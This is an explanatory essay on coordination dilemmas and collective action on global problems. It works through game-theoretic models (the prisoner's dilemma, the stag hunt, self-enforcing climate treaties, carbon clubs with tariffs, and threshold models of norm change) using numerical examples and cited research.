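# Coordination dilemmas and the prospects for collective action on global problems

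## What a coordination dilemma is

In a coordination dilemma, every member of a group would be better off if they all acted in a certain way, but each has a reason not to. In some cases, each member does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. In others, cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others do it too, and nobody can be sure that they will. Examples include fishing fleets that empty a sea, drivers who jam a road, and states that would all like a stable climate but keep burning coal.

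Such situations go by several overlapping names. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, uses "social dilemma" for any case in which people who pursue their own aims separately end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes collective action problems, which involve a conflict of interests, from pure coordination problems, in which the parties lack only information, as when two friends agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. Global problems usually contain some of both, and they are harder to solve because no world government can compel a state to do its part.

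Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers simple models of these situations. Two small games cover most cases.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the Rand Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the first game. In early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor offers the same deal to two accomplices held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison but get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get light sentences on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts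 as defecting.

Numbers make the structure plain. Higher is better, and the first number in each cell belongs to player A.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

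Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting. The same is true for any payoffs where defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone.

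Talk does little here, because a player who fully believes the other's promise to cooperate still earns more by breaking their own. A penalty works better, provided someone can collect it. If some authority took 2.5 from a player for every defection, the defector's payoffs would fall from 5 to 2.5 and from 1 to −1.5, and cooperation would give the higher payoff whatever the other player did.

### The stag hunt

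The second game comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which hunters must work together to catch a deer, but any of them might leave his post if a hare ran by. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, assigned payoffs to a version with two hunters. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

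| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B hunts stag, A does best to hunt stag too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If B hunts hare, A does best to hunt hare, for a payoff of 3 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, but they may still end up in the second.

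Hunting stag is risky because it succeeds only if the other hunter turns up. A hunter who thinks this will happen with probability *p* expects 4*p* from hunting stag and is certain of 3 from hunting hare, so stag is the better bet only when *p* is above three quarters. At even odds, hunting stag is worth 2. The problem is much worse in larger groups. If ten hunters must all keep their posts, each needs to be at least 75 percent sure that the other nine will all do so, which means being about 97 percent sure of each one if their chances are independent.

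The two games call for different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the incentives. In the stag hunt, changing beliefs may be enough, because once each hunter is confident that the other will come, neither gains by staying away. A credible announcement or a way to check on the other can supply that confidence. However, in a population used to hunting hare, the first few who switch to stag go hungry. And as Skyrms pointed out, the standard theory describes what a rational hunter does with given beliefs but explains little about how beliefs change.

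Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms credits the idea to Hobbes and Hume and works through an example, and his method gives the same result with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with a 60 percent chance after each round that there will be another, so they play 2.5 rounds on average. Each player is either a defector, who always defects, or a retaliator, who cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Two retaliators earn 3 each per round, or 7.5 each on average over the whole game. A defector who meets a retaliator gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for an average total of 6.5, so the best response to a retaliator is to be one too. Against a defector, however, a retaliator averages only 1.5, while another defector averages 2.5. The repeated game is therefore a stag hunt, in which the prospect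 of future rounds makes cooperation possible but a player who cooperates still risks meeting a defector.

### Ten countries and a public good

Now suppose that each of ten countries can either cut its emissions or not. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. A country that cuts alone has a net loss of 2.5. If all ten cut, each receives 10, for a net gain of 6.5.

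| Other countries that cut | Net result if this country cuts | Net result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |

Each cut gains the group 10 at a cost of 3.5, but the country that makes it would always be 2.5 better off not cutting. This is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for no country to cut. Unlike in the two-player game, some players can gain by cooperating even if the rest do not. Four countries that cut together would each net 0.5, slightly more than if no country cut, which makes possible the partial agreements studied in the theory of stable coalitions.

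The constant gap of 2.5 is a simplification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks argue that each extra unit of a shared benefit is usually worth less than the one before. If so, the temptation not to contribute grows as others contribute more.

The benefit of a cut is a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) defined a public good as one that cannot feasibly be withheld from the other members of a group if any member consumes it. Someone who enjoys such a good without contributing to it is free riding. Collective action can also fail because nobody contributes, in which case the good is never produced and no one can free ride on it.

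The economist Mancur Olson argued that in a large group "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for helping. Many social scientists before him had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. But one member's dues make no noticeable difference to a large union or lobby, and the member benefits from its victories whether or not they pay. Olson's best evidence was that no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes, even though governments can appeal to patriotism, ideology and a shared culture.

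The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label is too strong, because Olson made an exception for small groups. Their members may well provide some of a public good voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them, and the largest members tend to bear a disproportionate share of the burden. This exception matters a good deal for global problems, because a few large states or companies may account for most of the outcome.

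The other famous statement of the problem is the biologist Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons", an article published in *Science* in 1968. In his example, herdsmen share an open pasture. Each owner keeps all the income from an extra cow, while everybody shares the damage to the grass, so each herdsman keeps adding cows until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote. His main subject was population growth, and his remedy was coercion. A pasture differs from a public good in that herdsmen who hold back leave more grass for those who don't, whereas a country that cuts emissions shares in the benefit of its own cut. The ideal still includes some grazing, so the herdsmen need a limit and some way to keep to it.

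### How contributions combine

In the ten-country example the contributions add up, but this isn't always the case. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways contributions can combine, and Scott Barrett, another economist, later applied the distinction to global problems.

In a sum-of-efforts problem, the outcome depends on everyone's combined efforts. Warming, for example, depends on the world's total emissions, wherever they come from, and antibiotic resistance grows with total antibiotic use.

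With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. Smallpox eradication is an example, because the virus could spread again from any country where it still circulated. Similarly, a ban on spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would fail as soon as one capable state broke it. Suppose the ten countries each receive their benefit of 10 only if all of them pay 3.5. A country that pays nets 6.5 if the other nine also pay and loses 3.5 if any of them doesn't, while a country that stays out gets 0. The dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which paying makes sense for a country if it believes the chance that all the others will pay is above 35 percent.

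In the third case, a single best effort is enough. One successful vaccine design can protect people everywhere, and one design for cheap carbon-free power can serve every grid. If one country pays 3.5 and each of the ten countries gains 10, the paying country nets 6.5 and would rather pay than go without. The other nine net 10, so each country would prefer that another did the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of case a "volunteer's dilemma", in which a group needs only a few volunteers and each member is better off if others volunteer. If the members can't predict what the others will do, they may end up with no volunteers.

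### Conventions and social norms

Groups often settle these games without a formal agreement. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) analysed the simpler case. Roughly, it defined a convention as a regular way of behaving in a recurring situation that people follow, expect one another to follow and prefer to follow as long as the others do, although a different one could have served instead. Driving on the right is the standard example. An established convention needs little policing because people who depart from it alone put themselves at a disadvantage, as a driver on the wrong side of the road risks a crash.

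A social norm can hold even where people are tempted to break it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argued in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow a norm if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it too, and may punish those who don't. If anyone who defects on a cooperating partner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma suffers disapproval worth 2.5, but nobody blames a player for defecting on a defector, the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2.5, below the 3 for mutual cooperation. The other payoffs stay the same, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Such a norm changes incentives only for people who expect others to follow it. This is why a norm can last for generations but also collapse quickly, and why researchers look for tipping points in its spread.

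### Which game fits which problem

In models of climate change, the predicted outcome depends on the choice of game. CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem* models in three ways how two countries, labelled China and the US, choose between restricting emissions and carrying on as usual. If each likes best to carry on while the other restricts, and likes least to restrict alone, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If each likes best that both restrict, there are two equilibria, as in the stag hunt. If each likes best to carry on while the other restricts, but likes least that neither restricts, they are in a game of chicken, and exactly one country restricts in each equilibrium. The three versions differ only in how the countries rank the outcomes, and that ranking can change, for example when renewable power becomes cheaper than coal.

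Whether a problem is a free rider problem also depends on who the players are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats climate change as one between nations that last through time, but apparently not between individuals. Rich people alive today can leave most of the damage to the poor of later generations, so they would not be better off if they had all limited their emissions.

A pandemic involves several games at once. Someone who refuses a vaccine and relies on other people's immunity is a free rider, eradication depends on the weakest link, and vaccine research may need only one success. For AI, the AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* attributes part of the danger to developers and nations pursuing their own interests. Many critics of a halt to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field) assume a prisoner's dilemma,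 in which each state does better to race whatever its rival does. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is instead a stag hunt, because the risks of war and of losing control of the technology are so great that a state would hold back if it were confident its rival would too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues present a model that can produce either game, depending largely on how bad each state believes a loss of control would be.

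## Models of agreements that must enforce themselves

No court can force a state to keep a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members would rather keep it than break it or leave. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing. Since the early 1990s they have modelled how many members a self-enforcing treaty can keep and how much it can achieve. Most of the models concern pollution, but the reasoning applies to any good that outsiders can enjoy without contributing.

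### Repetition and the speed of detection

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a retaliator's threat to defect forever works only if the other player cares enough about future rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of a point in the next round. It is low for players who are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.

Two retaliators get 3 in every round, and the whole stream is worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every round afterwards, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means that

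δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The earlier example, with its 60 percent chance of another round, passes this test. But the calculation assumes that the other player notices a defection at once. If it takes two rounds, the cheat collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ²) + δ². Then δ² must be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71, which is more than the 0.6 in the example.

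In general, an agreement holds only if δ raised to the number of rounds that cheating goes undetected is at least 0.5. A player with a δ of 0.95 gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for at least 14 rounds, but with a δ of 0.8 four rounds are enough. Quick inspection can therefore make up for a lack of patience, and agreements about things that are easy to hide, such as progress in AI, are harder to sustain.

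The general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If a game has no known last round and the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each player a higher average payoff than they could guarantee themselves whatever the others did. That minimum is 1 in this prisoner's dilemma. Constant cooperation meets the condition because it gives each player 3. So does an arrangement in which A always cooperates and B defects in every third round, which averages 2 for A and 3.67 for B. Constant defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not whether players will cooperate or on what terms.

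It also sets no limit on the number of players, which is hard to reconcile with Olson's argument about large groups. In the previous section's example of ten countries, each cut costs the country making it 3.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1, so each nets 6.5 per round if all ten cut. A country that stops gets 9 for one round, and then nothing if the other nine stop in response. In theory, this threat deters any country with a δ above 0.28. But the other nine would each still net 5.5 per round if they carried on without the defector, and they would give that up by punishing it. They therefore have good reason to meet and agree to overlook the offence.

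Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore required that the countries that must carry out a punishment not be able to do better, as a group, by forgoing it. He called this collective rationality, arguing that diplomats meet face to face and can take up any joint gain they see. With this requirement, patience no longer helps beyond a certain group size. With the payoffs used here, a group of four can sustain full cooperation because, if one country stopped cutting, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing to cut. A group of five can't, because the remaining four would still gain by continuing.

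### A treaty among ten countries

A country can also undermine a treaty by never signing it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled the number of signatories, the terms of the treaty and the behaviour of outsiders together. In a simple version based on the ten-country example, each country either cuts or does not. The countries first decide, one by one, whether to sign. The signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

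Outsiders never cut, and signatories cut only if there are at least four of them, because three would lose 0.5 each. If four countries sign, each nets 0.5, while each of the six outsiders nets 4. This coalition is stable because no country gains by leaving or joining. If a signatory left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. A coalition of five is unstable because a member that left would raise its payoff from 1.5 to 4 while the other four kept cutting.

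The treaty yields a total of 26, out of the 65 that the ten countries would share if all of them cut. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the general rule. The stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country, which here is 3.5. Changing the benefit while holding the cost at 3.5 gives these results:

| Benefit of each cut to each country | Stable number of signatories | Net result for a signatory | Net result for an outsider | Total achieved | Total possible |
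|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 10 | 0.25 | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 33 | 165 |

When the benefit doubles from 1 to 2, the number of countries that cut falls by half. The total still rises from 26 to 33, but it falls from 40 to 20 percent of what is possible, and the shortfall grows from 39 to 132. Fewer countries take part because the treaty depends on the threat that others will stop cutting if one leaves. When cuts are very valuable, two countries gain by cutting even if nobody else does, so a third can leave without fear that they will stop. When cuts are barely worth their cost, every country's participation is needed and any departure ends the treaty. Barrett's 1998 paper found the same inverse relationship. Full cooperation is impossible among even three countries on some problems and possible among 200 on others, but nearly all the world's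 states can sustain it only "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

The coalition stays small when countries can choose how much to cut. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example from an early version of Barrett's model, in which each extra unit of abatement costs more than the last. Ten identical countries acting alone abate 40 units each and gain 38,000 in total. If three of them sign a treaty, they raise their abatement to 120 units each while the rest stay at 40. The total gain rises to 57,200, far below the 200,000 that full cooperation would bring. A fourth country would earn 5,600 inside the treaty and 6,200 outside it, so it stays out. In this version, the treaty has three members however many countries there are. If a country leaves a larger coalition, the remaining members abate less, but the leaver loses too little from this to make it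 stay.

### What keeps the coalition small

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews three decades of research on self-enforcing environmental agreements. Without additional incentives, the standard models typically produce treaties with two or three members. The review attributes this result entirely to the models' stability test, in which a country considering leaving expects every other member to stay.

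How much a treaty achieves can depend heavily on how governments expect others to respond if one country leaves. If each of the ten countries believed that any departure would destroy the treaty, all ten would stay, since each would lose 6.5 by leaving. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, two economists whose work the review covers, proposed an intermediate assumption, in which a country works out which others would leave after it did. On the payoffs used here, this makes a coalition of eight stable as well as the coalition of four. A member of the eight nets 4.5. If it left, the remaining seven would not hold together, because each would net 3.5 and could hope for 4 as an outsider once the coalition had shrunk to four. The first country to leave would also end up with 4, so it does better to stay. Eight signatories bring the total to 52 out of 65, twice as much as four do.

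Assuming that all countries are alike also leaves open which of them will sign, since every signatory would rather be an outsider. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) uses a model in which countries differ in population. A country gains by joining only if the other members together have no more than twice its population. Small countries therefore have the strongest incentive to free-ride, because joining would sharply raise their own effort per person and hardly change anyone else's. In other models, differences between countries produce large treaties. But Grabisch and colleagues note that in one prominent case the extra members are countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little damage, so the treaty grows without cutting emissions much further.

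The results also depend on the mathematical form of costs and benefits. Across the four forms in the FAO text, the stable number of signatories ranges from none to all. Large treaties appear only where full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve without it. In most of these models, damage rises smoothly, but a known threshold for catastrophe would change the incentives.

Getting countries to join a treaty and stay in it is harder than getting them to comply. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had argued that states keep their treaties out of respect for international law, and that sanctions have little to do with it. Their critics replied that states comply easily because they sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett assumed that every signatory complies perfectly, and in his basic model this produced no extra cooperation. The worst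 a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to stop countries from leaving also stops them from cheating.

### Minimum participation and conditional pledges

Many proposals try to change the game so that more countries want to sign. One is a clause that says the treaty binds nobody until a given number of countries have ratified it. If the ten-country treaty required all ten, a country that refused would give up 6.5. A country that ratified early would risk nothing, because it would not have to cut until the others were bound too.

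The clause may not be believable, however. If nine countries have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine can still net 5.5 each by going ahead without it. The tenth expects them to do so and holds out for the 9 it would get by free riding. One response is to ask less of every country. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, found that if the usual standard for a credible threat is relaxed somewhat, countries will often do better with a treaty that requires full participation and sets its terms accordingly. If a treaty asked each country for only a tenth of a full cut, the nine would each lose only 0.55 by refusing to go ahead without the tenth. They might well accept that loss to prevent free riding, though the treaty would also deliver only a tenth of the benefit.

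A conditional pledge ("I will if you will") works in a similar way but can start without a treaty text. Each country announces that it will cut if the others do, and the pledges take effect together, so no country has to risk going first. This also changes each country's incentives, because its own pledge now influences everyone else's.

The economist Martin Weitzman made a related case for negotiating a single carbon price. Under a common price, each member commits to matching the others, and negotiators have to agree on only one number instead of a separate quota for every country. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how much this can change the price a country prefers. He assumed that a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. Countries acting alone would set an average price of about $3, because each ignores the harm to the rest. With a tariff to keep everyone in,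 the common price that would suit each region best was $28 for the United States, $38 for the European Union and $14 for China. The median across regions, weighted by the size of each economy, was $28.

However, a pledge does not bind a country to cut. Once the other nine have cut, the tenth is 2.5 better off if it does not, just as in the original dilemma. The countries can reduce this danger by cutting in small steps. With ten equal stages and a check after each one, a cheat would gain only 0.25 before the rest found out and stopped. Every country would still gain by cheating in the final stage, so this works best when no stage is known to be the last. As in the repeated game, it also depends on how quickly cheating is detected.

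Softer conditions create a different problem. If four of the ten countries say they will cut once four have agreed to, the other six know they can safely do nothing.

### Trade penalties

In the models described so far, countries can punish a free rider only by supplying less of the public good, which hurts them too. William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the first models of climate policy, argued for penalizing free riders with a modest tariff on their exports instead. Such a tariff harms the free rider and can benefit the country that imposes it, because a large buyer can push down the price it pays for foreign goods. Members of the agreement then have no reason to leave free riders unpunished.

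William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested it in a model of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. With a carbon price of $25 per ton or less, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent secured more than 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

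In his example, with a carbon price of $25 and no tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off joining the other rich countries than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off joining, partly because it would escape the tariff and partly because it would collect tariffs from the remaining outsiders. The club breaks down at high carbon prices because the cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply while the cost of the tariff stays the same.

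Penalties of this kind make joining a coordination problem, even though supplying the public good remains a prisoner's dilemma, as Barrett (2000) pointed out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. Suppose that each member of the ten-country treaty can impose a loss of 0.4 on every outsider without losing anything itself. A country that joins still loses a net 2.5 from its own cut. It therefore stays out when there are four members, because the penalties total only 1.6, but joins when there are seven, because they total 2.8. If nine countries have joined, the tenth will too, but if none has, no country wants to be first. Barrett's 1998 paper noted that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with non-members and that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such device.

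The obvious objection to the club's tariffs is that outsiders will retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that they would not, and proposed amending trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Governments that dislike the club may not agree to such an amendment. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, modeled a club whose outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs, and found that it could still bring in every country. If the EU and the US started the club, the highest carbon price at which every country would join was $53 per ton, which would cut global emissions by 18.6 percent. If China was also a founder, the price could rise to $89 and the cut to 28 percent, about two thirds of the reduction that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would achieve in their model.

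In the same model, a tax on the carbon content of imports, like the EU's border charge, did far less, removing at most 3.4 percent of the excess emissions that free riding causes. The tax does not cover goods that countries do not trade, and because it relies on industry averages for each country, it gives an individual foreign factory no reason to cut its emissions.

Bourany (2025), in *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, is less optimistic about universal membership. In his main model, the best club has a carbon price of $110 and a tariff of 50 percent, and it leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Iran and some other fossil fuel producers. These countries would lose more from a high carbon price than from being shut out of trade completely. When outsiders retaliate together, members have more reason to leave a club with a high carbon price and moderate tariffs, and a small club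 may break up. But a club that is already large can threaten a trade war so damaging to outsiders that all of them join.

These replies depend on the largest economies first agreeing among themselves, which is itself a cooperation problem. The models also assume that governments base their decisions on careful calculations of national income. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that severe trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Nordhaus himself presented his results as an extended example. He thought that governments should tie climate policy to trade only if the benefits justified the danger to the trading system.

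### Linked issues and technologies that spread

Tariffs are one example of linking issues, in which countries tie a public good to something they can withhold. The link can also be a reward. If members of the ten-country treaty shared research worth 3 to each member and kept it from everyone else, each country would be 0.5 better off signing than staying out, whatever the others did, so all ten would sign. But members must be willing to exclude others. If the research made clean energy cheaper, keeping it secret would leave outsiders burning more coal, and members would suffer from the extra emissions. A link works best when members lose little by excluding outsiders, which is one of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club.

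Barrett's 2000 article concluded that side payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain, because someone must then enforce the payments. Nordhaus added that bargaining over money can split a coalition. Suppose three countries plan to share a gain of 300 equally, but a majority can decide the split. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another pair can then overturn that deal. Grabisch and colleagues found that a charge for leaving can support a larger treaty, but a state willing to leave may also refuse to pay the charge.

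Some technologies become cheaper or more useful as more countries adopt them, which can end the dilemma by turning it into a stag hunt. Suppose a cut costs a country 3.5 if no other country has made one, and 0.35 less for each one that has. Once eight countries have adopted the technology, the ninth pays 0.7 for a cut that brings it a benefit of 1, so it adopts without any treaty. The tenth then does the same, and no country gains by switching back.

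But countries will not necessarily reach the better equilibrium on their own. With these numbers, three countries acting together would gain 0.2 each, but a fourth would still lose 1.45 by joining them, so adoption could stall at three. A temporary subsidy could cover the losses of the fourth to eighth countries as each one adopts, which add up to 3.75 if earlier adopters keep the technology. Going from three countries to ten would raise the total gain by about 75. Paying for the subsidy is a volunteer's dilemma, but the subsidy is much smaller than the gain, and a few large countries could fund it. This remedy works only if there is a suitable technology whose costs fall as it spreads.

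## Models of how a large population changes a norm

A treaty has at most a couple of hundred possible members, and they can meet and bargain. A norm may have millions of followers, most of whom will never meet, but like a treaty it has to enforce itself. It can do so even if nobody likes it, because people want to conform when they expect everyone else to, as Young (2015) noted in *The Evolution of Social Norms*.

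In a simple model of a painful custom such as foot-binding, a family that keeps the custom loses 1 unit of welfare, while a family that drops it loses 4 units times the share of other families that still keep it, through disapproval and poorer marriage prospects. When all the others keep it, a family that drops it loses 4 instead of 1, so every family keeps it, although each would be better off by 1 if they all stopped. Once a share *x* of the others have dropped it, a family that drops it loses 4(1 − *x*), which is less than 1 only if *x* is above three quarters. Above this tipping point, the remaining families do better to drop the custom, and below it, the families that have dropped it do better to take it up again.

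These are the payoffs of the stag hunt described earlier with 4 subtracted from each, so the tipping point is still 75 percent. Other changes to the payoffs can move it. If a shared stag were worth 6 instead of 4, hunting stag would be the better choice once half the others did it. If somebody also gave 2 to everyone who hunted stag alone, a quarter would be enough.

Longer relationships have a similar effect. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma from the first section, which lasted 2.5 rounds on average, retaliating is the better strategy if at least half the population are retaliators. If the game lasts ten rounds on average, the tipping point falls to about 6 percent.

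People may also misjudge how close they are to the tipping point, because those who dislike a norm often pretend to support it. Social scientists call this preference falsification. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lists it among the explanations researchers have offered for why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union came as a surprise.

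### Thresholds and gaps

In the example of the custom, every family has the same tipping point. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) let people differ by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, whom Granovetter called the instigator, breaks a window. This is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window,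 but nobody else joins.

Ninety-nine of the 100 people are the same in both cases, but a newspaper would probably report a crowd of radicals in the first and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. Granovetter concluded that inferring what people want from what the group does is risky. Likewise, a population that keeps an old norm may be almost identical to one that has abandoned it.

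If a share *r* of the group is acting now, the share acting in the next period is the share whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. The process stops when these two shares are equal. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lie close together, very few people act. As they spread out, the number acting rises slowly, reaching about six when the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is about 12.2. Just above that value, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold has not changed.

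Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, 37 percent of crowds will have no instigator. Another 14 percent will have exactly one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds will produce one rioter or none, while others from the same city may have large riots.

Macy and Evtushenko stated that for everyone to join, more people must be willing to act at every level of participation, from zero up, than are already acting. A group of 100 people who would each act if just one other person did never starts, however strongly they want change, because nobody will go first.

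This fragility partly depends on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes act too early or hold back too long, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. By their formula, between three and four people in the crowd with the gap would act at the outset with nobody to copy, enough to get past the gap. With these errors, most of the unpredictability disappeared, and groups with no instigator sometimes started a cascade by accident. These effects were stronger in larger groups.

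### Why the safer equilibrium tends to win

In the stag hunt, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare does better on average by hunting hare, so game theorists call the equilibrium in which both hunt hare risk-dominant. In a game like this one, a new norm is risk-dominant if its tipping point is below one half.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models populations in which people usually switch to whatever has been working better but occasionally choose at random. As the random choices become rarer, the population spends almost all of its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is therefore called stochastically stable. Peyton Young published a similar result in the same year.

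The reason is that the stag equilibrium is easier to leave by accident than the hare equilibrium. Among 100 hunters who all hunt stag, about 25 must switch at the same time before hare becomes the better choice. If all 100 hunt hare, about 75 must switch before stag becomes the better choice. Suppose each hunter has a 10 percent chance of trying the other option in any round. Then at least 25 hunters will switch at once roughly once in 75,000 rounds, while at least 75 will do so less than once in 10⁵⁰ rounds.

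These numbers also show why the result may be a poor guide to any society's actual future. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites the economist Glenn Ellison's finding that random errors can take an extremely long time to move a population. It also cites a more basic objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who showed that any stable state can be the long-run outcome if error rates differ between states in the right way. For example, stag hunting would prevail in the long run if discontented hare hunters experimented often and contented stag hunters almost never did, though the wait would still be far too long to matter. People who campaign for a new norm experiment deliberately and together, so they don't have to wait for dozens of independent errors.

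### Private signals and public events

Small uncertainties about payoffs can also decide which equilibrium people reach, without a long wait. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 using models called global games. Suppose the value of a hare, *θ*, varies from day to day, and each hunter sees it with a small private error. Whatever the other hunter does, hunting hare is best if *θ* is above 4, and hunting stag is best if it is below 0. Between those values, both hunting stag or both hunting hare could be an equilibrium if the hunters knew *θ* exactly.

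A hunter who observes a value just under 4 should also choose hare, because there is about an even chance that the other hunter saw a higher value and will hunt hare, which makes stag worth only about 2. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter who sees a slightly lower value, and so on down to 2. The opposite argument starts from values below 0 and runs up to 2. Both hunters therefore hunt stag when they see a value below 2 and hare when they see one above it. At the original value of 3 they hunt hare, the risk-dominant choice, even though each is almost certain that both would gain from hunting stag.

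Cooperation can result when acting costs little enough. *Coordinating Climate Action Under Uncertainty* (Smyrniotis, 2022) models two countries that are unsure whether one of them can repair the climate alone or both must act. If a country's evidence is evenly balanced between these cases, its action has a 50% chance of making the difference whatever the other does. It therefore expects at least half the benefit from acting, and acts if the cost is lower than that. The other country can count on this, and extending the same reasoning step by step leads both to act whenever joint action is needed and could work. This requires a milder policy than one that would make acting best in every case.

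These arguments depend on private information. If a respected hunter publicly announces that the stag hunt is on, each hunter knows that the others heard it and that they know everyone else did. The announcement is then common knowledge, and both equilibria become possible again. Smyrniotis notes that a government's intervention can serve as such a signal.

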